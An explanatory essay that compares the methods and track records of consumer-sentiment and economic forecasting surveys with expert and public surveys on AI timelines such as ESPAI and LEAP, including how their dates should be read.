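# Reading expert surveys on AI timelines in the light of consumer sentiment research

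## What do consumer sentiment surveys and AI timeline surveys ask?

An expectation survey asks people what they think will happen. Universities and central banks have run such surveys on the economy since the 1940s, and the best known in the United States is the University of Michigan's monthly survey of households. Since the 2010s, researchers have also asked AI specialists, and more recently the public, when machines will be able to do the work that people do. Researchers call the answer an AI timeline, meaning a person's or group's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

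Newspapers tend to report both kinds of survey as a single number, as in "consumer sentiment fell to 74" or "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047." The 74 is a score for consumers' mood and doesn't forecast any particular event, while 2047 is one point on a curve of probabilities. The difference is easiest to see in the questions, starting with the older survey.

### Katona's index

George Katona, a psychologist and former economic journalist, started the Michigan survey in 1946. American households had come out of the war with large savings in bank accounts and war bonds, and many economists feared a slump once military orders stopped. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, commissioned Katona to find out what people planned to do with the money. He argued that income and savings determine whether a household can buy a car or a refrigerator, but that whether it buys one this year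 also depends on how secure its members feel, because such purchases can nearly always wait. If many households grow uneasy in the same few months, spending can drop before anyone has become poorer. Economists had income statistics but no measure of unease, so Katona decided to survey households about it.

The Index of Consumer Sentiment rests on five questions, which people can answer without doing any arithmetic. In paraphrase:

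- Is your family better or worse off financially than it was a year ago?
- Will it be better or worse off a year from now?
- Will the next twelve months bring good or bad times for business in the country as a whole?
- Will the next five years or so be mostly good times, or will they include spells of high unemployment or depression?
- Is this a good or a bad time to buy big things for the home, such as furniture or a stove?

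For each question, Michigan's staff take the percentage of favourable answers and subtract the percentage of unfavourable ones. Statisticians call this difference a balance statistic. They add 100, so that the score cannot go negative, and round to a whole number. With $X_1$ to $X_5$ for the five scores, the published formula is

$$\text{Index} = \frac{X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5}{6.7558} + 2.0$$

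The divisor ties the index to its level in 1966, the base period, and the added 2.0 corrects for a change in the sample design in the 1950s. Here is a month with invented answers:

| Question | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family finances, past year | 35 | 40 | 95 |
| Family finances, next year | 30 | 20 | 110 |
| Business, next twelve months | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Business, next five years | 38 | 52 | 86 |
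| Time to buy household goods | 45 | 40 | 105 |

The scores add up to 486. Dividing by 6.7558 gives 71.9, and adding 2.0 gives an index of 73.9.

If five respondents in every hundred switch from an unfavourable to a favourable answer on one question, that question's score rises by 10 and the index by about 1.5 points. A question's score depends only on the gap between the favourable and unfavourable shares, so 45% against 40% gives the same score as 10% against 5%, though in the second case nearly everyone is neutral. The index can range from 2, if every respondent answers every question unfavourably, to 150, if every answer is favourable. The reading of 73.9 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other months' readings, and is not a percentage, a growth rate or a date.

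Michigan has collected these answers every month since 1978 from at least several hundred households. It interviews some of the same households again six months later. In 2024 it moved the interviews from the telephone to the web. The Conference Board, a business association, publishes a rival index based on five similar questions.

### Households' forecasts and economists' forecasts

Michigan's monthly release includes both the sentiment index and a figure for expected inflation. Reporters often treat the two as one thing, "consumer expectations", but they come from different questions, and the inflation answers don't enter the index. For the inflation figure, Michigan asks households whether prices in general will go up, go down or stay the same over the next twelve months, and then by about what percentage. It asks another pair of questions about the next five to ten years, and reports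 the median answers. Unlike an index reading, a household's twelve-month inflation answer can turn out to be wrong, because it can be checked against official price statistics a year later.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began its Survey of Consumer Expectations in 2013. About 1,300 heads of household answer online each month, and each stays on the panel for up to a year. For inflation, the bank shows them a set of ranges, from prices falling by 12% or more to prices rising by 12% or more, and asks them to divide 100 percentage points among the ranges. An answer that spreads probability over several outcomes instead of naming one is called a density forecast. The bank's staff then fit a curve to each person's percentages and calculate a typical value from it. A household that is sure of 3% and one that thinks anything from 0% to 8% is possible may end up with the same typical value,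 but the bank can still tell them apart by how they divided their points.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has a narrower set of respondents. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter, about 30 to 40 economists at banks, consultancies and universities forecast output, unemployment, inflation and other series over the coming quarters. They also give density forecasts for inflation and output growth, and the probability that real output will fall in each of the next few quarters. The published data list each forecaster under a constant number instead of a name, so anyone can follow one economist's record over the years.

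That recession question is the closest thing in economics to a question about AI timelines, because respondents give the probability of an event within a stated period. Katona's five questions resemble the AI survey questions about whether AI will be good or bad for people, rather than those about dates.

### Who answers the AI surveys

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports an early and much-quoted survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They collected about 170 answers from attendees of two conferences, members of the Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can handle most human professions at least as well as the typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked by what years they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability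 that such a machine would exist. Later surveys kept the phrase and the three probabilities but changed the definition.

The largest of the later surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a small research project in California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the methods explains that her team writes individually to everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The venues were NeurIPS and ICML at first, and from 2023 also ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The invitation describes the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and the team pays respondents, around $50 each in 2023, so that people without strong views on the subject also take part.

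Grace's team asks most questions of a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the survey can cover many questions but take each person only about 15 minutes. This also lets the team give two versions of a question to comparable groups. They tested the wording beforehand by having people say aloud what they understood as they took the survey, and they have kept the questions almost identical from wave to wave.

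Two of those questions supply nearly all the headlines, and their definitions, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out, are close without being the same:

- High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor, or FAOL, arrives when for every *occupation* somebody could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

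Both definitions concern what is feasible, so they could be met even if firms chose not to replace any workers with machines. Both are also far stricter than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". ESPAI and Müller and Bostrom both use the label HLMI, which can confuse even specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports ESPAI's HLMI figure with Müller and Bostrom's older, laxer definition. A reader of that review would think researchers had estimated when a machine would match a typical worker, but they had estimated when one would outperform everyone at everything.

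The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is the newest of the regular surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in 2025 because hardly anyone had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI, as the institute explains in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP surveys a standing panel about once a month, whereas ESPAI draws a new sample for each wave. The panel began with a little over 300 experts (computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers), about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. Organisers pick superforecasters for their strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, regardless of what they know about AI. Most questions change from wave to wave, covering topics such as robotics, security or the economy, but a few are repeated.

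When no official statistic can settle a question, the Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks about the panel itself. One headline question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that each one fitted best. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first presented this as an ordinary probability but returned to the question's wording after critics objected, as commenters under its *Introducing LEAP* noted with approval. The critics were right, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may still put the chance of rapid progress close to zero.

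Surveys of the general public mostly ask about feelings. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. This question measures sentiment in Katona's sense. A few surveys, including LEAP, also ask the public for dates. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has asked adults how many years they think it will take to reach several levels of AI.

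### From three answers to a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. A fixed-years question asks how likely HLMI is to exist within a set number of years, such as ten or twenty. Grace's team randomly assigns each respondent one type of question for the whole survey, to avoid confusion.

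Either way, the three pairs are points on a cumulative distribution. If $T$ is the year in which HLMI arrives, the cumulative distribution is the function

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

which gives, for any year $t$, the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. It can only rise or stay level as the years go by. It need not reach 100%, because a respondent may think that HLMI will never come.

A hypothetical researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. These answers imply a 40% chance of arrival between 2032 and 2045, another 40% over the following 45 years, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2090 or never. A newspaper would report that this researcher expects HLMI in 2045, although the researcher sees a 50% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year.

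The researcher's probability for 2060 has to be estimated from the points they gave. A straight line from the point at 2045 to the point at 2090 gives 63%, and a smooth curve that climbs quickly and then flattens gives somewhat more. Analysts therefore choose a family of curves, fit one to each respondent's three points, and combine the fitted curves into one for the group. The New York Fed's staff similarly fit a curve to each household's inflation answer. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reworked ESPAI's data in this way and rated how much each choice affected the final curve. The rule for combining the individual curves made a large difference, while letting those curves take more flexible shapes made hardly any.

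### The newest results

The latest ESPAI wave dates from December 2024 and had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, in an announcement titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 wave's 50% points as 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Those dates are 69 years apart, though most readers would take the two definitions to mean the same thing.

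LEAP's more recent eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition also requires that the system cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. As with the scenarios, the event to forecast was a vote in which more than half of LEAP's panelists agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

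The median expert gave this an 80% probability. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

"AGI by 2050" is a slightly wrong summary, because the 2050 date is conditional on an outcome with an 80% probability. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, but the correction always makes the date later.

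LEAP's 2050 also isn't directly comparable to ESPAI's 2047. ESPAI's HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and may cost five times as much as people. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in both respects, yet its experts gave a date two and a half years later. They were different people and were answering about a vote, so this difference shouldn't be given much weight, but it does show that a forecast year means little without the question behind it.

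In the same LEAP wave, the institute also asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with the technologies of a century, such as electricity, a 24% chance that it will rank with those of a millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will reach the top level, whose example is the rise of humans. This is a density forecast, like those the New York Fed collects. The institute also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over twenty years will be positive, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public chose "somewhat" or "very" positive. That question is closer to Katona's than to any that professional forecasters answer.

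### Where the comparison breaks down

Economic surveys are repeated often, and their forecasts can soon be checked. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has run some 230 quarterly rounds since 1968, and within months of each one the government publishes the figures the economists were forecasting. Respondents learn from their errors, and outsiders can learn which respondents to trust. ESPAI has had four rounds in eight years, on an event that has not happened and will happen only once. If HLMI arrives in 2040, that outcome will be compatible with both a 30% and a 60% forecast of its arrival by then, and will be only weak evidence in favour of the researcher who gave the higher one. Partly to get round this problem, LEAP includes questions that resolve within the year, such as how long a software task AI can complete, though a good record on those may not carry over to a question about 2050.

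Michigan also publishes its first results within weeks of asking, while the December 2024 ESPAI answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts released them, a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Grace calls the answers rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts, and defends collecting them on two grounds. First, policy makers have to act on some guess about AI, and the guesses of many well-informed people are usually better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Second, commentators had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the answers show that this was false. The second defence holds even if every date in the survey turns out to be wrong, and Katona could have defended surveys of household mood in a similar way.

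The surveys also differ in how clearly they define the event. Inflation has an official definition, which a statistical agency applies every month. No agency will announce HLMI, and respondents have to imagine what "every task" includes. LEAP's definition of AGI is about as careful as any, but a footnote in the institute's own announcement describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Two panelists in 2045 could agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

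The last difference is that households help to bring about what they describe. If enough families expect bad times and put off buying a car, car sales fall and the economy weakens a little. Katona thought consumer mood was worth measuring only because people act on it. AI researchers do build AI, and there may be a weak feedback loop of the same kind, because investors and governments commit money when they believe that human-level AI is near. But no researcher brings HLMI closer by writing 2035 instead of 2050 on a questionnaire, whereas a family that calls this a bad time to buy, and then does not buy, contributes slightly to the bad times it expected.

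## Have surveys of consumers and economists predicted the economy?

Economists can check forecasts of inflation and recession directly against what happened. A sentiment reading can't be right or wrong, so they test whether the index would have improved a forecast of something else, usually consumer spending. Spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy and was the subject of Katona's original argument.

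### How economists test a sentiment index

Consumer sentiment and spending tend to rise and fall together. Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang (2003), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?*, calculated an average correlation of 0.43 between US consumer spending and the two main sentiment indexes since 1970. But forecasters already have last quarter's spending, incomes, interest rates and share prices, so they want to know how much an index improves a forecast that uses those data. Economists call this improvement incremental predictive power.

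Researchers measure it in four steps:

1. Pick the quantity to forecast, usually the growth of inflation-adjusted consumer spending in the next quarter.
2. Fit a regression that predicts it from figures already on hand, such as recent growth in spending and income.
3. Add the last few readings of the sentiment index and fit the regression again.
4. Compare how well the two versions do.

The version with sentiment is

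$$\Delta c_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i S_{t-i} + \gamma' Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta c_t$ is the growth of spending in quarter $t$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $S_{t-i}$ is the sentiment index $i$ quarters earlier, $K$ is the number of past readings (usually four), and each $\beta_i$ measures how much spending growth tends to change when that reading is one point higher. $Z_{t-1}$ stands for all the other variables, dated before quarter $t$, and $\gamma$ for their coefficients. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of spending growth not accounted for by the equation. Without the sentiment terms, the equation is the baseline forecast.

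If the index holds no information beyond $Z$, every $\beta_i$ is zero, and a standard test shows whether the data rule that out. But with decades of data, a coefficient can be clearly different from zero and still too small to be useful. Researchers therefore also report the adjusted $R^2$, the share of the variation in spending growth that the equation explains, less a penalty for each variable in it.

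Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox (1994), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?*, ran the test that most later work copies. Past values of the Michigan index explained nearly 14% of the variation in spending growth on their own, but only about an additional 3% when combined with other forecasting variables. They concluded that sentiment had some incremental predictive power, "though probably not a great deal".

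### Thirty years of results

*The Predictive Power of the Index of Consumer Sentiment* (Howrey, 2001) used quarterly data from 1962 to 2000 and added variables to a regression a few at a time. The typical error below is the regression's standard error, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Variables in the regression | Adjusted $R^2$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's spending, income, unemployment, interest rate and share prices | 0.23 | 2.51 |
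| The same, plus last quarter's sentiment | 0.28 | 2.42 |
| The same, plus sentiment in the current quarter's first month | 0.37 | 2.27 |
| The same, plus first-month unemployment, interest rate and share prices | 0.41 | 2.19 |
| The same, plus first-month spending and income | 0.76 | 1.40 |

Last quarter's sentiment is highly statistically significant, but it reduces the typical forecast error by less than 4%. The error is still around two and a half percentage points, while spending grew by a little over 3% a year. In the last row, where Howrey includes spending and income for the quarter's first month, sentiment is no longer statistically significant. Michigan publishes its March index shortly after the end of March, and the government publishes March spending about a month later, so the index helps a little for those few weeks until the official figures come out.

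Howrey fitted his spending equations to the whole period and used official figures that statisticians had since revised, and he said that both choices needed checking. A forecaster in 1985 could not have used data from 1995 or the revised data for 1984. Croushore (2004), in *Do Consumer Confidence Indexes Help Forecast Consumer Spending in Real Time?*, checked both using an archive of the figures as agencies had first published them. Using only the data available at each date, he forecast the next quarter with and without the indexes and compared the errors. The indexes gave no significant help, and in some cases made the forecasts significantly worse. Some economists had expected the indexes to do better under these conditions, because people know about their own pay and plans before the statisticians do. Croushore tested both the Michigan index and the Conference Board's, whose questions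 Bram and Ludvigson (1998), in *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?*, had found more informative.

Garrett and colleagues looked for a stronger relationship at the state level, calculating retail sales from sales-tax receipts in 43 states and the District of Columbia and running the same test on each. With other variables in the equation, the Michigan index was a significant predictor in 19 of the 44, where it explained 4.6% more of the variation on average. They judged its practical value "at best, limited". *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* (Ludvigson, 2004), a literature review, also found that the surveys contain some information about future spending, but that much of it is available in other indicators and the rest adds a modest amount.

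The most favourable results are for longer horizons and bad times. *Consumer Sentiment and Consumer Spending* (Wilcox, 2008) reported that answers to the five Michigan questions improved forecasts more reliably over four quarters than over one. Its forecasts for 2001 to 2007 were about one percentage point too high on average without the questions and about half a point too low with them. The questions improved forecasts in the 2001 recession, the slow recovery of 2002 and the slowdown of 2007, but made them worse in the boom years of 2005 and 2006. This pattern comes from seven annual forecasts, and any method that leaned pessimistic would produce a similar one. A Bank of Canada paper, *The Usefulness of Consumer Confidence Indexes in the United States*, also found the indexes worth attention in periods of high economic or political uncertainty.

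The newest test is *Forecasting with Feelings* (2025), by José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols of the Kansas City Fed. Their baseline model predicts spending growth from spending and labour income in the current and previous three quarters. They then built six versions that add different Michigan and Conference Board sentiment measures, and averaged the forecasts. They fitted the models on 1967 to 2019 to keep the pandemic's swings from distorting them. Over the past thirty years, the forecasts with and without sentiment were nearly the same at every horizon from one to four quarters. Most of those years fall inside the fitting period, which if anything favours the models with sentiment, because they have more variables.

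### Why a strong correlation adds so little

In 1993 Fuhrer, an economist at the Boston Fed and one of Carroll's co-authors, used a regression to show that income, unemployment, inflation and interest rates accounted for roughly 70% of the movement in the Michigan index from 1960 to 1990. People feel better when incomes rise and worse when prices or unemployment do, and they learn about these changes from the news or at work. The index therefore tracks spending largely because both follow the same economic conditions.

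Only the remaining 30% can improve a forecast that already includes those variables. Part of it is sampling error, since Michigan was interviewing about 500 households a month, and part is a mood that never affects what people buy. Fuhrer's equation made its largest errors around the turning points of the business cycle, where forecasters would most like extra information. But after the 1990–91 recession, confidence jumped in the first half of 1991 and several economists took this as a sign of recovery. Output then grew at only 0.9% in the second half.

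### News or mood

Even if consumer sentiment adds only a little predictive power beyond other economic data, that addition may reveal how the economy works. One explanation is that households know things official statistics do not yet show, such as that a local factory is cutting shifts, and the index pools what they know. Another, which Katona believed, is that optimism itself moves the economy. Economists call this "animal spirits", Keynes's phrase for spontaneous confidence.

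In *Consumer Confidence and Economic Fluctuations*, Matsusaka and Sbordone (1995) asked whether unfounded pessimism could slow the economy. They used vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on its own past values and those of all the other variables. After they controlled for fundamentals such as money growth, interest rates and government spending, past sentiment still helped to predict gross national product and accounted for 13% to 26% of its unexpected variation. This share is much larger than the one Carroll and colleagues found for spending, but it doesn't establish that pessimism slows the economy, because households that noticed layoffs early and reported them to the Michigan survey would produce the same result without causing a slowdown.

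In *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, Barsky and Sims (2012) tried to determine whether unexpected changes in confidence reflect baseless optimism or news about future productivity. They used answers from 1960 to 2008 to the Michigan survey's question about business conditions over the next five years. Baseless optimism should raise spending quickly and then wear off, while good news about productivity should be followed by a slow, lasting rise. They found the slow rise. After an unexpected one-standard-deviation increase in confidence, output and consumption hardly moved at first, but ten years later both were about 0.6% higher than they would otherwise have been.

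They then built a model of the economy in which households see a signal

$$s_t = g_t + n_t$$

where $g_t$ is the true growth rate of productivity and $n_t$ is an error that households cannot tell apart from it. A positive $n_t$ makes people optimistic for no good reason, and this is what the paper means by animal spirits. Barsky and Sims chose the model's parameters so that simulated data behaved like the real data. In the fitted model, true news produced 52% of the surprises in confidence, animal spirits 25% and measurement error 22%. Animal spirits produced 1% or less of the unexpected variation in output at any horizon.

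To check whether their model's assumptions had excluded animal spirits in advance, they also chose parameters that would make animal spirits matter as much as possible. This required prices that almost never change and a central bank that ignores output. Spending then jumped immediately after a rise in confidence, which does not happen in the data.

The result depends on a model that takes productivity as given, so households cannot affect it. The model also leaves out, as Barsky and Sims acknowledge, the possibility that people spend because they expect others to spend. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with data for individual American states, to remove influences common to each state, and largely agreed that confidence reflects news. When they included the Great Recession and the years of near-zero interest rates, animal spirits mattered somewhat more.

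Barsky and Sims also explain that so many earlier studies found little because they looked one quarter ahead, where there is little to find. In the long run, surprises in confidence account for more than 30% of the unexpected variation in output and consumption, even under a method that attributes any shared movement to output and consumption first. This evidence is thin in one respect, because the years 1960 to 2008 contain fewer than five separate ten-year periods.

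### Low sentiment and steady spending since 2022

In June 2022 the Michigan index fell to 50.0, its lowest reading up to that time and below anything in the 2008 financial crisis. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending still grew by 2.5% to 3% a year from 2022 to 2024, though someone relying on the index would have expected households to cut back.

Fuhrer's old equation partly explains this. In it, each extra percentage point of inflation lowers the index by about 4.3 points, and each extra point of unemployment lowers it by about 1.6. In mid-2022, inflation on the measure he used was close to 7%, five points above the Federal Reserve's target, which would lower the index by about 21 points. Unemployment was near a fifty-year low, but that adds few points. Households were angry about prices, but most had jobs, rising pay and savings left over from the pandemic, so their ability to spend had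 not fallen nearly as much as their mood.

Inflation had fallen to around 3% by 2024, but sentiment had only partly recovered. Marijn Bolhuis, Judd Cramer, Karl Oskar Schulz and Lawrence Summers argued in *The Cost of Money Is Part of the Cost of Living* (2024) that official inflation leaves out mortgage and loan rates, and that including borrowing costs explains most of the gap between actual sentiment in 2023 and the level that official data would predict. Partisanship also moves the index, because supporters of the party that loses the White House become pessimistic almost immediately.

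Michigan's index can also diverge from total consumer spending because its balance statistic counts every household equally, while households that spend more have a larger effect on the spending total. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of households by income accounted for about half of all consumer spending. If those households feel rich while the rest feel squeezed, a low index and strong spending can both be accurate.

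Sentiment and spending diverged again in 2025, when the prospect of higher tariffs lowered the index to 52.2 in April and May. The Kansas City Fed's economists published their test that May, with forecasts for the rest of the year. Including the fall in sentiment changed predicted spending growth by no more than half a percentage point over the next two quarters, and the forecasts showed no sharp contraction with or without it. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said that month that "the link between sentiment data and consumer spending has been weak". Spending grew at an annual rate of about 2.5% in the second quarter and 3.5% in the third. In January 2026 the index was 56.4, about a fifth lower than a year before.

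### Forecasts of inflation

Surveys that ask for a number have done better, at least on inflation. The best-known comparison is *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (2007), in which Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei tested four ways of forecasting American inflation a year ahead. Three were statistical: equations based on past inflation alone, equations that add measures of economic activity such as unemployment, and models that infer expected inflation from interest rates. The fourth took the forecast directly from a survey, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Livingston survey (which has polled economists since 1946) and the Michigan survey of households. They tested all four only on years after those used to fit the statistical models.

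The surveys gave the most accurate forecasts. Interest-rate models did poorly, and combining the surveys with statistical forecasts hardly improved on the surveys alone. Households in the Michigan survey were only slightly less accurate than the professionals, which surprised many economists. The surveys probably did well because people notice changes, such as a central bank becoming serious about inflation, while an equation fitted to past data keeps projecting old patterns until enough new data arrive.

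Later work mostly agrees about the professionals. In *Forecasting Inflation* (2013), Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared many models with the judgement of Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters, and found the judgement very hard to beat. Models came close when they started from a good estimate of current inflation and moved slowly towards a long-run trend, which Faust and Wright took from surveys.

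Professionals' advantage over households depends on inflation staying within a familiar range. Early in 2021 the median professional expected American inflation of a little over 2% that year, and it came to nearly 7%. In February 2021 the median household expected prices to rise 3.3% over the next twelve months, and they rose 7.9%. Households came closer only because they nearly always give a higher number than professionals do.

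The main fault in household inflation answers is the habit of answering about 3%. For most of the 2010s the Michigan median was between 2.5% and 3%, while consumer price inflation averaged less than 2%. Ang and colleagues tested survey forecasts from 1985 to the early 2000s, when inflation averaged about 3%, so the usual household answer happened to be about right. Souleles (2001), in *Consumer Sentiment*, examined almost twenty years of individual Michigan answers and found that the errors did not average out even over that period. Households underestimated how far inflation would fall in the early 1980s, and again in the 1990s.

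People seem to judge inflation by the prices of things they buy often. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, in *Is the Phillips Curve Alive and Well after All?* (2015), traced a rise in household inflation expectations between 2009 and 2011 to the price of oil. Professionals' forecasts hardly moved in those years, and inflation stayed low. A rise in household expectations can therefore reflect little more than higher petrol prices.

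### Forecasts of recessions

Economists have predicted recessions poorly. In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund examined monthly averages of private forecasts for dozens of countries, published by the firm Consensus Economics. He found that forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead. By April of the recession year, they had still not predicted two-thirds of them.

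Forecasts were no better in the next decades. Hites Ahir and Loungani looked at 77 countries, 49 of which were in recession in 2009. By April 2008, the consensus had predicted none of those recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), by Zidong An, João Jalles and Loungani, covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually expected a recession year to be worse than a normal one, but they lowered their forecasts in small steps and underestimated the fall in output until the year was almost over. Official forecasters such as the IMF did as badly as private ones, so fear of upsetting clients can't explain the failure.

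An average of point forecasts is a harsh test of whether economists can predict recessions, because an economist who sees a 30% risk of recession will reasonably still forecast growth. The Survey of Professional Forecasters avoids this problem by asking respondents for the probability that output will fall. In late 2022 they put the chance of a fall in the first quarter of 2023 at about 47%, one of the highest figures in the survey's history. Output grew. That doesn't prove the 47% forecast wrong, but anyone who relied on it to plan for a recession that year prepared for one that didn't happen.

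Sentiment has a slightly better claim here than it has on spending. Howrey turned his equations into recession probabilities and gave them a quadratic probability score,

$$\text{QPS} = \frac{2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(P_t - R_t)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of quarters, $P_t$ is the forecast probability, and $R_t$ is 1 if the recession came and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst possible score is 2. For a recession at some point in the next four quarters, over 1972 to 1999, a model with output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates scored 0.162. Adding sentiment improved this to 0.130. But when Howrey let the model use only the data available up to each date, the scores were 0.176 and 0.172, and he regarded differences below 0.004 as noise from his simulations.

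The results for individual recessions were not encouraging. In the second quarter of 1990, just before a recession, the model with sentiment and share prices gave a 21% chance of recession within a year, while the model without them gave 28%. Two quarters later, with the recession under way, the figures were 76% and 38%, so sentiment had helped to confirm the recession but not to predict it. In April 2001, a month after another recession had begun, the model with sentiment gave a 22% chance of a recession quarter that year, barely above the historical frequency of about 20%.

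*Economics of walking about and predicting unemployment in the USA*, by David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson, makes the bolder claim that consumer expectations data predicted all of the last six American recessions 6 to 18 months ahead, and that the data for 2021 and 2022 were consistent with another. In *What does consumer sentiment tell us?*, the economist Arnold Kling objected to Blanchflower's work on this subject. He argued that a pattern found by trial and error needs to be checked on a second set of cases, and that the United States had had only four recessions since 1982. He put the chance of a recession below 25%. The committee that dates American recessions has recorded none in 2022 or 2023, so the rule failed on the first new case after the six.

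### Which surveys have earned trust

Professional forecasters have been most reliable on inflation over the coming year, in periods when inflation behaves roughly as it has recently. Their forecasts of output growth are useful over a shorter span. Tom Stark of the Philadelphia Fed found in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2010) that the survey generally beat simple statistical benchmarks at short horizons, but that its accuracy fell quickly at longer ones. Professional forecasters have been very unreliable on the timing of recessions, so a consensus forecast of growth is poor evidence that no recession is coming.

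Households' median answer about inflation is usable if the reader expects it to be too high in ordinary times and checks recent changes in petrol and food prices. The sentiment index is a timely and fairly accurate record of how households feel. It is slightly useful as a guide to spending in the weeks before the official figures appear, and perhaps more useful when the economy is weak.

Professional economists have done best at predicting a quantity that changes slowly. An AI timeline, like a recession forecast, predicts when an established pattern will break, and economists have done worst at forecasts of this kind.

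## How have forecasts from AI surveys turned out so far?

HLMI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score the surveys' forecasts of when it will. But survey organisers have also asked about nearer events, such as when AI would write a hit song or how well it would do on a mathematics test, and several dozen of those questions now have answers. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Their forecasts that AI would have little effect on jobs and the wider economy over the same years were more accurate.

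### ESPAI's task milestones

In the 2016 wave, Grace's team asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a simple sorting program. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in less than a year. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked which of these tasks AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. Because a lab could need up to a year to achieve a feasible task, he compared the results with the researchers' forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. They had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and he counted ten that had been achieved.

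Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. It is half the score Howrey used for recessions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

After changing his verdict on two tasks, Levermore gave the researchers a score of 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if 1.5 times nearer. Their dates were therefore about right on average. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 Asterisk essay on the same milestones, also called them "just right".

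A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because ten of the 32 tasks happened, and a forecaster who knew that total and gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. But Levermore scored the researchers strictly. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten, he scored them as having given it 10% at 5.5 years. They also knew something about which tasks would come sooner. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened from 0.19, his figure before the correction, to 0.31.

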